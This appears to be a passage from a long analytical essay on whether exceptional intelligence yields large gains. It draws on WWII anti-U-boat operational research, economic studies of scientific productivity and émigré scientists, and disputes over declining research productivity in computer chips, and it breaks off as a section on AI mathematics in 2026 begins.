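Colin Baxter emphasises the Torpex depth charge. He notes that Coastal Command had only one U-boat kill before 1942, and that crews joked about how weak their old bomb was. The research section had pressed for better explosives, but other people had to invent and make them.

Aircraft and escorts also mattered a great deal. In late 1942, threatened convoys lost 75 ships in 43 days without air cover and 24 in 38 days with it, or about 1.7 a day against 0.6. In pack attacks during 1941 and 1942, each U-boat sank 0.88 ships on average when a convoy had one to four escorts and 0.34 when it had ten to fifteen. The scientists helped win the argument for more long-range aircraft by estimating that each would save 16 ships in its lifetime, but factories still had to build them. By the spring of 1943, the Allies also had radar that U-boats couldn't yet detect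 and were again reading U-boat messages.

The patrols over the Bay of Biscay, which U-boats crossed on their way to the Atlantic, are more disputed. Williams predicted that they would decide the campaign. Aircraft sank 28 U-boats there between May and early August 1943. Then the U-boats went back to crossing underwater by day, and only three of the next 162 were lost. Sir John Slessor, who led Coastal Command during that campaign, gave the scientists "a great deal of the credit" in 1946, but he disparaged strategy by slide rule in his autobiography, as Weapons and Warfare points out.

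David Waters, a former historian on the Naval Staff, thought such hunting was a poor use of aircraft. *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945* (Waters, 2023), a set of his essays first published in the 1990s, compares the hours flown and aircraft lost for each U-boat sunk. He found that convoy escorts did best by both measures and hunting patrols did worst by a wide margin. If he is right, the scientists' advice in this case may have been mistaken. Neither he nor the Air Ministry is a neutral judge, since he had argued for convoys for decades and the ministry was describing its own service.

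Nobody can divide the victory into shares. The squadron trial remains the best evidence of what the scientists achieved, because so little else changed.

### Neglected problems, data and authority

Defenders of the claim can reply that these problems were easy and that people had merely neglected them. Waters supplies good evidence for this. Naval commanders in the age of sail knew that large convoys were safer. Waters also found records from 1918 in the Admiralty's basement, in which Atlantic convoys averaging 15 ships had half the loss rate of Mediterranean convoys averaging 7.5. He thought Blackett's group could have used those records to establish in hours that larger convoys were safer.

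The navy once had better data. As Waters explains in *Seamen, Scientists, Historians and Strategy*, London insurers used to charge lower premiums for ships in convoy, based on losses that the Admiralty reported to them. This gave the navy a running measure of how well convoys worked, which it lost after Parliament abolished the convoy system in the 1870s.

But neglect of this kind may be common, even among experts. Lloyd (2021), in *Tactics and Operational Research in the Battle of the Atlantic in WWII*, built a computer model of two convoy battles. In the model, U-boats sank far more ships when a pack attacked together than when each boat attacked alone, as their commander had ordered. This suggests that the Germans also left a large gain unused, though a model can't prove that real crews could have managed to attack together.

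The gains shrank as the scientists fixed each problem. A kill rate of 2.5 percent can rise at most 40-fold. By 1944 it had risen 16-fold, so it could rise at most another 2.5-fold. The Germans also responded to each innovation, as Walton notes in a paper on Coastal Command. In 1944 they introduced the Schnorkel, a tube that let a U-boat recharge its batteries while submerged, and aircraft search methods became much less effective. Large operational gains may therefore come in bursts, when someone first examines a neglected activity or when conditions change.

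Intelligence had a high marginal return in these operations only once the scientists had access to records and to someone who was able to change orders and willing to listen. Rollo Appleyard, an electrical engineer serving in the navy, worked out a mathematical analysis of convoy defence that the Admiralty printed in 1918, but Waters says nobody acted on it. Blackett's section, by contrast, worked inside Coastal Command's headquarters and could go directly to its commander. Even there, officers once decided to develop a 600-pound bomb at a meeting without the scientists, which the Air Ministry calls almost certainly a mistake.

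It's less clear how much of the gain came from exceptional ability. The Air Ministry says academic eminence was not essential for the work and that few of Coastal Command's problems needed intricate mathematics. Blackett thought the best officers were too busy in senior posts to analyse records in detail. Some of the gain probably came from giving people with scientific training enough time to study the records.

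### When a better procedure counts as a breakthrough

Defenders of the claim might also say that the scientists did more than routine work. They redesigned procedures, which takes insight, so perhaps their successes were breakthroughs rather than operational gains.

This argument is somewhat persuasive for the depth charges, which needed a new detonator, but much less so for No. 502 Squadron, which flew the same patrols with the same aircraft and nearly the same maintenance organisation. The squadron's 61 percent gain was plainly operational. If it counts as a breakthrough because somebody had to think of it, so does almost any large improvement in any job.

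The claim would then be true by definition, because any operational gain large enough to refute it would no longer count as operational. We also couldn't use it to predict anything about ordinary work. Even if a country doubled its output by rescheduling its factories, defenders of the claim could still say that intelligence adds little to routine operations.

To avoid this, we have to decide what counts as an operational gain before we know how large it is. By that standard, the Atlantic cases count against the claim's first step, that output in routine work levels off as ability rises. It may still be true that extra ability adds little when people must follow a procedure they can't change, though the Army's signal teams make even that doubtful for hard tasks. Even if it is true, it doesn't limit how much an organisation could gain by letting able people rewrite its procedures.

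## Dismissed and emigrating scientists: how much concentrated talent matters

The scientists at Coastal Command had ability, but they also had neglected problems to work on, good records and a commander who listened. To measure what ability itself contributes, it helps to study cases in which able scientists left or joined institutions for reasons unrelated to their research. In 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome academics. Many Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed, and leading scientists occasionally die unexpectedly. In each case, economists have compared the people and places affected with others that weren't.

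People who discuss such events often conflate three claims: that a few people produce most of the important work, that able people become more productive by working side by side, and that nobody else would have done their work. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. For example, the most productive person in a field could be easy to replace, and an inventor could do work that nobody else would have done without having able colleagues nearby.

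### The unequal output of scientists

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted how many papers individual chemists and physicists had published. For every 100 who had published one paper, roughly 25 had published two, 11 had published three and one had published ten. According to *Lotka's law*, the number of authors with *n* papers is proportional to 1/*n*². If nobody writes more than 100 papers, this formula implies that the 6 percent of authors who write at least ten produce about 45 percent of all papers.

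The physicist William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, offered an explanation in 1957. To publish a paper, he argued, a scientist has to think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop, write it up adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper and persist with the corrections. Failing at any of these steps means no paper, so Shockley multiplied the eight abilities together instead of adding them. Someone 50 percent better than a colleague at each one would then produce

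1.5⁸ ≈ 26

times as much. Workers in ordinary jobs differ far less, even when the jobs are complex.

This can happen even if hardly anyone is good at everything. Suppose one person in six is at least 50 percent better than typical at any one step, and skill at one step is unrelated to skill at the others. Only about one person in 1.7 million would be that good at all eight. But about one person in 320 would reach the same output, 26 times the typical level, through some combination of strengths. This is because the logarithm of output is the sum of eight logarithms, which tends towards a bell curve.

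The model also fits the bottom of the distribution. Zener (1968) describes a laboratory where more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years, while a very small fraction wrote a large part of the papers. He tried to estimate the number of factors from the shape of the curve, but this requires an assumption about how much people vary on each factor. For example, two factors on which people differ by 125 percent give the same spread as eight on which they differ by 50 percent.

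Records of output therefore can't tell us which abilities matter, or even whether all the factors are abilities. A good laboratory would work just as well in the formula. Several of the abilities on Shockley's own list, such as persistence, have little to do with intelligence. (Shockley later became a prominent supporter of eugenics, and the blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* finds the roots of those views in this paper.)

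Shockley counted papers, whatever their quality. In 2016 Roberta Sinatra and colleagues proposed a similar formula for the number of citations a paper receives, which they treat as *Q* times *p*. The factor *p* is luck and changes with every paper, while *Q* belongs to the scientist and stays the same throughout a career. *Author Impact* (2020), a review of ways to measure and predict scientists' influence, gives the formula for estimating it:

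*Q* = exp(⟨log *c*⟩ − *μ*),

where ⟨log *c*⟩ is the average logarithm of the citations to a scientist's papers and *μ* is the average logarithm of luck. Suppose that three papers have 5, 20 and 80 citations, which gives a geometric mean of 20. If a paper with typical luck and a *Q* of 1 gets 10 citations, this scientist's *Q* is 2. Sinatra and colleagues found that *Q* helped predict the impact of later work. They also found that a scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to come at any point in the sequence of papers, which suggests a large element of luck.

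### Talent, luck and early success

Anything that raises the citations to all of someone's papers, such as a famous university or a fashionable subject, also raises *Q*, so *Q* doesn't measure ability in the way an aptitude score does. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) describes periods in which the same person's work has unusually high impact, so one constant isn't enough to summarize a career. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) applies Sinatra's method to films, music and books as well as science, and finds that luck plays a substantial role in all of them.

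Differences in talent may not be needed to explain the data. In the model behind *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021), scientists cite a few papers at random and copy some of those papers' references, so papers with many citations collect still more. The original version doesn't fit Sinatra's results, but an improved one could explain why the same scientists have many successful papers. Scientists may still differ in talent, but their citation counts can't prove that they do.

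Sociologists call this process *cumulative advantage* because early success makes later success easier. Suppose two equally able scientists start with one grant each and compete for many more, and each one's chance of winning the next grant is proportional to the number that scientist already holds. In the long run, every split between them is equally likely, so there is a 50 percent chance that one ends up with at least three times as many grants as the other.

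Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt reported in 2018 that young Dutch researchers whose applications scored just above the cutoff for a grant received more than twice as much funding over the next eight years as those who scored just below it. Reviewers had rated the two groups almost the same. The study compared funding, so it doesn't show how much more the winners discovered.

### Differences within the top one percent

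Tests taken in childhood avoid part of this problem because 12-year-olds don't yet have scientific reputations. In 1971 the psychologist Julian Stanley started the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which gave very able American children of about that age the mathematics part of the SAT, a university entrance test meant for 17-year-olds. The test was hard enough to separate children who would all have scored near the top of an ordinary school test.

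Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow spent more than 25 years following 1,586 people whose early test scores were far above average. In 2008 they compared those who had reached the same level of degree, and found that the higher scorers were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. This suggests that differences in ability matter even within such an able group. But the higher scorers may also have had more interest in science or more help from their parents, and having a patent doesn't mean someone made a breakthrough.

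In a 2020 paper, Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule studied an even more selective group, the 2,272 teenagers who took part in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Each country sends a few of its best young mathematicians, who can score up to 42 points. They found that each extra point was associated with 2.6 percent more mathematical publications later in life and 4.5 percent more citations. If these percentages compound, a competitor who scored ten points more than another would publish about 29 percent more papers and receive about 55 percent more citations.

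These differences are moderate compared with Shockley's factor of 26, but much larger ones appear when the result is rare. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that Olympiad gold medallists were 50 times as likely as people with doctorates from the ten best departments to win the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. As with the Army's signal teams, a large ratio on a very hard task can be explained without a special law for breakthroughs.

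The score is a noisy measure of ability because it comes from only six problems over two days, and this noise would make ability look less important than it is. A gold medal can also help someone get into a good university, which would have the opposite effect. Neither study had a control group, and people with high scores differed from the others in unmeasured ways. Still, the benefits of ability show no sign of leveling off in two samples of very able people, which supports the claim's second step within the human range.

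Opportunity mattered as well. Competitors from low-income countries later received 56 percent fewer citations than those from high-income countries with the same Olympiad score. Each additional point is associated with 4.5 percent more citations, so this gap is equivalent to about 19 points. Many of the competitors from low-income countries probably never had the chance to become mathematicians.

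### Germany's dismissals of 1933

On 7 April 1933, just over two months after taking power, the Nazis passed a law to remove Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which employed most German professors. One Jewish grandparent was enough for dismissal. The law at first exempted some people, including veterans of the First World War, but many of them left anyway. By the end of 1934 German universities had dismissed 1,111 of their 7,266 researchers.

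The economist Fabian Waldinger's *Quality Matters* (2010) uses the fact that the Nazi dismissals affected mathematics departments unevenly. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 mathematicians and Berlin five of 13, while Hamburg and Munich lost none. The mathematician David Hilbert answered "There is really none any more" when the Nazi education minister asked him about mathematics in Göttingen.

The dismissed mathematicians were 18 percent of the profession but had written 47 percent of its work in leading journals, when papers are weighted by citations. This is good evidence that a minority produced a large share of the influential work. The 47 percent figure may be somewhat high because Waldinger counted 50 years of citations, and many of the dismissed mathematicians moved to the United States, where they could make their earlier papers better known.

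He then studied the outcomes of 690 students who received doctorates in mathematics between 1923 and 1938, including their careers decades later. He compared how these outcomes changed in departments that lost good professors with how they changed in other departments. The table gives his estimates of the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in the average quality of a department's professors.

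| Outcome for the student | Average, all students | Effect of better professors |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a leading journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had any citations in mathematics journals | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These effects are large, but they may include the harm of losing a supervisor halfway through a dissertation, which a student would suffer even if the supervisor were mediocre. Jewish students were also leaving Germany, though Waldinger got the same results when he excluded them. Because professorships are limited, a student who got one thanks to a famous teacher may have taken it from somebody else.

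### Colleagues and buildings

If able people make those around them more productive, the professors who stayed should also have done worse after losing brilliant colleagues. *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) tested this by comparing physicists, chemists and mathematicians in departments that suffered dismissals with those in departments that didn't, between 1925 and 1938. It found no measurable effect on the output of those who stayed, even when they lost very good colleagues.

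An earlier draft of *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009), however, estimated that losing a co-author of average quality reduced a physicist's output by about 13 percent and a chemist's by 16.5 percent. These estimates cover only pairs who had published together in the previous four years, many of whom worked at different universities and collaborated by letter. The abstract of the published article omits these figures, so they deserve less weight than the result for departments.

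Those who stayed might also have gained from the dismissals, for example by taking over money, equipment or posts, and this could have hidden a loss. Waldinger looked for signs that changes in funding or career incentives explained the result and didn't find them. A more serious limitation is that professors in the same department often worked on unrelated problems, whereas von Neumann and Neddermeyer at Los Alamos were trying to make the same bomb work. The study therefore provides evidence against the idea that being near brilliant people is enough, but little evidence about what happens when they work on the same problem.

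*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares how departments were affected by losing scientists and by losing buildings to Allied bombing. Dismissing 10 percent of a department's scientists reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss persisted. Destroying 10 percent of its buildings reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered. The remaining professors worked about as well as before the dismissals, and Waldinger attributes the lasting decline to replacements who were weaker than the scientists the departments had lost.

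The fourfold difference is hard to interpret because the dismissed scientists were better than average, while there is no reason to think the destroyed buildings were. Scientists in the 1930s also needed less equipment than they do now. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021) describes a study of laboratory fires, floods and explosions, which found a substantial and persistent fall in output among scientists who lost specialised equipment. Such equipment is much harder to replace than an ordinary lecture hall.

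### Refugee chemists in America

Many of the scientists Germany lost continued their work elsewhere. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (*German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, 2014) asked whether refugee chemists increased American invention. They chose chemistry because chemists patent much of what they invent, whereas the physicists who went to Los Alamos published and patented little of their secret work.

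"German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention" compares US patenting across 166 technical fields in which German or Austrian academic chemists held at least one patent. Refugees to the United States had patents in 60 of these fields, and the other 106 served as the comparison. After 1933, American inventors' patents, excluding those of the refugees, rose from 149 to 287 a year in the average refugee field and from 218 to 249 in the average comparison field. After allowing for other differences, such as the age of each field, the extra growth in the refugee fields was about 75 patents a year, or 31 percent.

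The refugees might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and colleagues therefore also used the fields in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they had no reason to plan careers in America. This raised the estimate to 71 percent. Antisemitism may have kept refugees out of the most promising American fields, which would have made the simpler estimate too low. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, turned down Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he looked too Jewish.

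Most of the growth came from people new to these fields, many of whom had never patented in any of the 166. American chemists who already worked in them did not become more productive, which agrees with Waldinger's finding about colleagues in Germany. The refugees seem to have mattered mainly because they drew other people into their subjects and trained some of them.

The size of the effect is hard to believe if taken literally. Only 13 of the refugee professors had American patents, 157 in all over fifty years. An extra 75 patents a year in each of 60 fields comes to 4,500 a year, though some may be counted in more than one field. The 13 professors are more likely a proxy for a larger group, including younger refugees who worked on the same subjects. Some of the growth may also have been unrelated to refugees, because the estimates fell most when Moser and colleagues allowed each field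 to continue its own earlier trend.

### Soviet mathematicians in America

Adding able people does not always increase output. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated. About 30 percent of them settled in the United States, according to a summary by the economic research organisation NBER. Borjas and Doran studied the effect on their American colleagues in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012).

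Decades of isolation had led Soviet and American mathematicians to specialise in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. Americans who worked on integral equations therefore faced many new competitors after 1992, while American statisticians faced few. Borjas and Doran compared people in these two situations.

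The Americans whose subjects overlapped most with Soviet ones published less than expected from their earlier careers, were less likely to write a very highly cited paper, and were more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing. The emigrants' own papers roughly made up for the lost output. Their doctoral students did better than other students at the same universities, but students of American professors in the same subjects did worse, by enough to outweigh the gain.

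Universities had a limited number of posts and journals a limited number of pages, at least for a few years, so a new arrival could publish only by displacing somebody. The patent office doesn't limit how many patents it grants, and chemical companies could hire more people. This contrast may explain much of the difference between the two studies.

The number of published papers is also a poor measure of what Americans learned from the newcomers. In 1990 Persi Diaconis, a mathematician then at Harvard, told the New York Times that visits by Soviet colleagues had been "fantastic". Americans may have published better ideas in the same number of papers, but those most exposed to competition produced fewer highly cited papers, which is evidence against a large benefit for them.

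### Who fills the gap

When a leading scientist dies, nobody arrives to compete for posts. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) compared the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly with the collaborators of similar scientists who lived. The bereaved collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover.

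Collaborators suffered more if they worked on similar ideas, according to an MIT News report on an early version of the study, while working nearby mattered much less. This fits Waldinger's results for the 1930s. Exchanging ideas on a shared problem helps somewhat, but a 5 to 8 percent loss is small compared with the differences between scientists. Part of that loss may also come from losing a powerful friend who helped them get grants.

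In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015) compared the specialities of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely with matched specialities whose leaders were still alive. After the deaths, collaborators published far fewer papers, but other scientists published 8.6 percent more on average. An unusually large share of these papers by other scientists became highly cited, and many were written by people new to the speciality.

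So the fields depended less on their leaders than the collaborators did. Newcomers may have held back while the leader was alive, perhaps because they didn't expect to win an argument with someone so well established. But the leaders had already made their names before they died, so we can't tell from the study whether somebody else would have made their discoveries if they had never entered the field.

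The isolation of Soviet mathematics offers rare evidence on that question, because two large countries, each with many brilliant mathematicians, developed the subject partly on their own for decades. Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold built a school in Moscow that made the Soviet Union strong in areas such as the mathematics of moving systems. Americans did far less in these areas than the number of American mathematicians would suggest. John Milnor and Raoul Bott made the United States similarly strong in the topology of manifolds, the study of curved spaces, and Borjas and Doran write that Soviet mathematicians never matched that work. They attribute the difference to which country happened to have the founder of each field.

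That is an interpretation of history rather than a measured effect, and some of the gaps had other causes. Statistics was politically dangerous in the Soviet Union because it could involve sensitive data, and computing needed expensive machines. The Soviet case is still the best evidence here that important work can remain undone for decades in a country with many able people.

The hydrogen bomb and the many cases of multiple discovery suggest that exceptional people are easier to replace, since several people or countries reached the same result within years of each other. One difference is that governments knew they wanted a hydrogen bomb and could assign physicists to it, while nobody ordered Soviet mathematicians to found an American-style school of topology. Exceptional people may therefore be hardest to replace when they choose a problem that others would not have thought of, which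 is the first ability on Shockley's list. Once a problem is famous and a government is willing to pay for the answer, a rival with enough able people has a good chance of solving it too.

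## Computer chips: rising research effort for steady progress

Chip makers have spent more than half a century on one well-known problem, fitting more transistors onto a chip. A transistor is a tiny electronic switch, and a processor with more of them can do more calculations. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, pointed out that the number of transistors on a chip was growing at a regular rate. The usual form of *Moore's law* is that this number doubles about every two years.

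Chip density doubled at a steady pace for decades, but each doubling took more research than the last. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Mukunda cites this result to argue that the power of intelligence is unlikely to keep increasing. If he is right, extra ability may eventually add little even to discovery, at least in mature fields.

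### Counting the researchers

Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort on computer chips rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing by about 35 percent a year. Since nobody has a list of everyone who has worked on chips, they added up what dozens of semiconductor firms spent on research and development (R&D) and divided it by the wage of a highly educated worker. By this measure, a firm that spends $100 million when such a worker earns $100,000 has 1,000 "effective researchers", even if some of the money went on equipment.

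Bloom and colleagues found similar patterns outside computer chips. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, a 2025 article in the magazine Asterisk, describes these findings but disputes their conclusion. Yields of major American crops grew by about 1.5 percent a year between 1969 and 2009, while research on them rose between 6- and 24-fold, depending on the crop. Across the US economy, research effort has risen about 20-fold since the 1930s, yet productivity has grown more slowly. Bloom and colleagues calculated that the country must double its research every 13 years to keep the economy growing at the same rate.

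For medicine, they counted the years of life gained as fewer people died of particular diseases. Research productivity fell for heart disease and for every type of cancer they studied, by factors of 1.2 to 25.

### Why steady growth takes more and more effort

*Research productivity* is the rate of progress divided by the research effort spent on it. The growth rate of a technology, *g*, is therefore

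*g* = *S* × *α*,

where *S* is research effort and *α* is research productivity. If research gets harder as a technology improves, *α* falls as the level of the technology, *A*, rises. A simple way to write this is

*α* = *c* / *A*^*β*,

where *c* is a constant and *β* measures how quickly research gets harder. If *β* were zero, a fixed number of researchers could keep a technology growing at the same percentage rate forever.

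The number of transistors on a leading chip rose about a millionfold, or 20 doublings, between 1971 and 2014. If research effort rose 18-fold over the same period, each doubling took about 15.5 percent more researchers than the one before, because 1.155²⁰ is about 18. This gives a *β* of about 0.21.

From this we can estimate that if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, the industry would have managed nine or ten doublings instead of 20, and chips would have improved about 700-fold instead of a millionfold. By 2014 each doubling would have taken more than eight years. The industry actually did about six times as much research over the whole period as it would have at the 1971 level, and got about twice as many doublings.

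Chips are a mild case by this standard. Crop yields rose only about 80 percent in 40 years, less than one doubling, and research effort still had to increase at least sixfold.

The formula doesn't set a ceiling on progress, since a fixed number of researchers would keep improving chips indefinitely, only more slowly. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) describes stricter diminishing returns: if each generation of a machine improves by half as much as the last, the machine can never more than double its original ability. The chip record doesn't show diminishing returns that severe.

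Researchers working at the same time also duplicate some of each other's work, so *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) conservatively estimates that 100 times as much research effort in one year is equivalent to speeding research up only about 30 times. At that rate, an 18-fold increase in researchers is equivalent to speeding research up only about 8.5 times. Some of the apparent decline may therefore come from duplicated work rather than harder problems.

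### Easier ideas, longer training and scarce equipment

The simplest explanation for the decline is that people find the easier ideas first. In chips, this effect is hard to separate from the physical limits on making transistors smaller. *Below the Surface* (2026) describes Moore's law as a case where physical limits and rising costs operate together.

A second explanation is what the economist Benjamin Jones calls the *burden of knowledge*. As a field advances, newcomers have more to learn before they can add anything. They can study for longer or specialise more narrowly, but narrow specialists need colleagues who know the rest. *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones, 2009) tested this with records of individual inventors and found that age at first invention, specialisation and teamwork had all risen over time.

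Longer training can't explain much of an 18-fold decline by itself. Someone who makes a first contribution at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses five of 40 working years, or an eighth of a career. Most of the effect would have to come from narrower expertise and the work of coordinating teams. The burden might also make ability more valuable, because able people learn faster, as they did in the Fort Ord experiment.

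Research may also run short of equipment. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City working paper, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk estimated how easily American researchers and their equipment could replace each other between 1968 and 2019. They put the elasticity of substitution at 0.7 to 0.8, which means that neither is a good substitute for the other. To see what this implies, suppose that researchers and equipment matter equally at the start, that the elasticity is 0.75, and that the amount of equipment stays fixed. With *n* times as many researchers, output is

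(½ + ½*n*^(−1/3))^(−3)

times its starting level. Ten times as many researchers would produce about 2.5 times as much, and no number of them could produce more than eight times as much. If one very able researcher simply does the work of ten ordinary ones, the same ceiling applies to ability. A researcher who found a way to manage without the equipment would escape it.

Particle physics is an extreme example of this kind of bottleneck. In 1964 three groups of theorists independently published the idea behind the Higgs boson, a particle connected with how other particles get their mass. Physicists didn't detect it until 2012, using a 27-kilometre accelerator and teams of thousands. Smarter theorists could not have settled the question in 1965 without a suitable accelerator, although smarter engineers might have built one sooner.

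### Disputes about the measurements

In 2021 Guzey, Rischel and colleagues published a long critique, *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* Their main objection is that the result depends on what counts as one idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that an idea improves chips by a fixed percentage. But a doubling added about 3,500 transistors to a 1973 chip and 134,000 to a 1982 chip, and by 2014 chips were gaining transistors more than a million times as fast as in 1971. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold.

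Both calculations describe the same history. With a *β* of 0.21, each researcher adds more transistors as chips improve, but a smaller percentage of the existing number. Which measure matters more depends on how the chips are used, but it is often the percentage, because many uses need several times as much computing for a noticeable improvement. For example, a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes half as wide needs roughly eight times as many calculations.

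Guzey and colleagues also point out that the definition changes between fields. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues count added years of life rather than percentage growth, because life expectancy has risen by a roughly steady number of years. But they use percentages for crop yields, which have also risen in roughly a straight line. Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit and that their real subject was exponential growth. They argued that if even straight-line progress takes exponentially more research, exponential growth must be getting harder to achieve.

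The figures for the whole economy are weaker evidence because they rely on *total factor productivity*, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. It fell by about 2 percent in the United States between 1973 and 1982, even though transistors per chip rose 38-fold and crop yields rose 16 percent. Recessions, badly allocated resources and free products such as Wikipedia all affect the statistic, so it is a poor measure of discovery.

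A newer study, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), separates inventions from the growth they lead to. It followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of R&D had increased, but that firms grew less after allowing for their patents. Asterisk reports from an earlier version that the average firm's ratio of patents to R&D spending had risen by 50 percent since 1977, though with enough uncertainty that it might not have risen at all.

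Firms may have become keener to patent minor inventions. To check this, Fort and colleagues also counted breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. The patents for the telephone and the typewriter both qualify. Firms now produce about three times as many breakthrough patents per R&D dollar as in 1977. This is good evidence against a general collapse in invention, but it is an average over all firms, so it doesn't show whether chips in particular became harder to improve.

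It is also unclear what a decline in research productivity would imply for AI. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) uses such a decline as evidence against forecasts that AI will transform the economy. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the think tank EIG, points out that it could imply nearly the opposite, because if the only problem is that each researcher achieves less, the remedy is more and better researchers, such as Amodei's country of geniuses. But EIG also questions whether research productivity has declined, citing Fort and colleagues. If they are right, the extra researchers might produce many inventions that firms fail to turn into growth.

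### More researchers, but how able?

None of these figures directly measures the marginal return to intelligence. Suppose, hypothetically, that an exceptional chip designer in 1971 achieved five times as much as an ordinary one, and that by 2014 both kinds of designer achieved one-eighteenth as much as before. Research productivity would have fallen 18-fold, but the exceptional designer would still achieve five times as much as the ordinary one. That advantage might even have grown as the work got harder, because in the Army's tests of signal teams, differences in ability produced the largest performance ratios on the hardest tasks.

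The decline does limit what a few exceptional people can achieve with known methods. If a field employs 18 times as many researchers to make the same percentage progress, each person, exceptional or not, contributes a much smaller share of it, so a small team of brilliant designers is unlikely to get far ahead of the industry by doing the same kind of work better.

A fall in the average researcher's ability may also explain some of the decline. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, note that the share of American workers employed in research has tripled since the 1960s. If the most able people were already researchers, the newcomers were probably less able on average. Ekerdt and Wu use data on earnings and on people who moved in and out of research to estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017.

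Earnings are an indirect measure of ability, and the estimate assumes a particular shape for the distribution of ability. Test scores provide some more direct evidence. Ekerdt and Wu cite Danish research that found a substantial drop in the average IQ of new doctoral students after Denmark expanded its doctoral programmes in 2002. In a later appendix, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) compared Americans from two surveys that began in 1979 and 1997. Scientists and engineers in the later survey scored lower on the AFQT, the test that all the US armed services use, than those in the earlier one, while other workers' scores showed no such change.

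Ekerdt and Wu also found that, among patents granted in the same year, inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s got about 43 percent fewer citations than those who had started in the 1980s. But the newer inventors had less experience, and Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that the burden of knowledge could explain part of the gap.

Bloom and colleagues' wage adjustment accounts for some of any fall in chip researchers' average ability, since firms usually pay less able researchers less. If average ability halved and the adjustment missed this entirely, the 18-fold increase in effort would shrink to about ninefold, which would still imply a large decline in research productivity.

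Guzey and colleagues propose a much larger correction. Bloom and colleagues' own narrower count, which leaves out research unrelated to semiconductors, already reduces the increase in research effort from 18-fold to eightfold. Guzey and colleagues halve that to fourfold by assuming that semiconductor researchers now work on more products besides processors. They then suppose that the typical chip researcher slipped from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile of ability as the best engineers moved into software, and that this cut each person's output of ideas to a quarter, which would cancel the remaining fourfold increase.

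They offer this to show how fragile the estimate is, and they think it implausible that the research needed for each doubling really stayed constant. The fourfold figure comes from studies of gifted children that recorded whether the children later had a patent or a publication, not how many ideas they had. But if the figure is even roughly right, small differences in ability near the top have enormous effects on chip research. That would undermine Mukunda's use of the chip figures, because the apparent decline would be evidence of how much talent matters.

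Bob Widlar, an engineer at National Semiconductor, is an example of such talent in the industry. Guzey and colleagues quote the historian Leslie Berlin on Widlar, whose designs at one point made up roughly 75 percent of the world market for analog circuits, a different kind of chip from the processors in Moore's law. His case can't show how often exceptional engineers matter that much, but an average over thousands of researchers would hide someone like him.

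### New approaches in old fields

A field can also jump ahead when someone replaces its main technology. Before transistors, computers used electromechanical relays and then vacuum tubes. An economist who studied only vacuum tube research might have found that progress was getting harder, and could not have predicted the transistor. Bloom said in an interview that individual areas obviously slow down, and that the question is whether enough new fields appear to make up for it.

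DNA sequencing is a more recent example. According to *Below the Surface*, the Human Genome Project cost about $2.7 billion, while sequencing a genome for research now costs less than $500. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the project also had to develop methods and produce the first reference genome. Much of the later fall in cost came from machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once instead of a few hundred. Three companies released competing versions between 2005 and 2007, so none had the new approach to itself for long.

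## AI in 2026: solved mathematical problems and small economic gains

Progress in chips has needed more and more researchers, but in 2026 progress in mathematics suddenly became much easier. In October OpenAI released hundreds of results on open problems, and in November a mathematician working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The economy changed much less. This looks like the pattern the claim predicts, and it allows a more direct comparison than the wartime cases because similar systems did both mathematical research and routine work at the same time.

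### Three results and the people behind them

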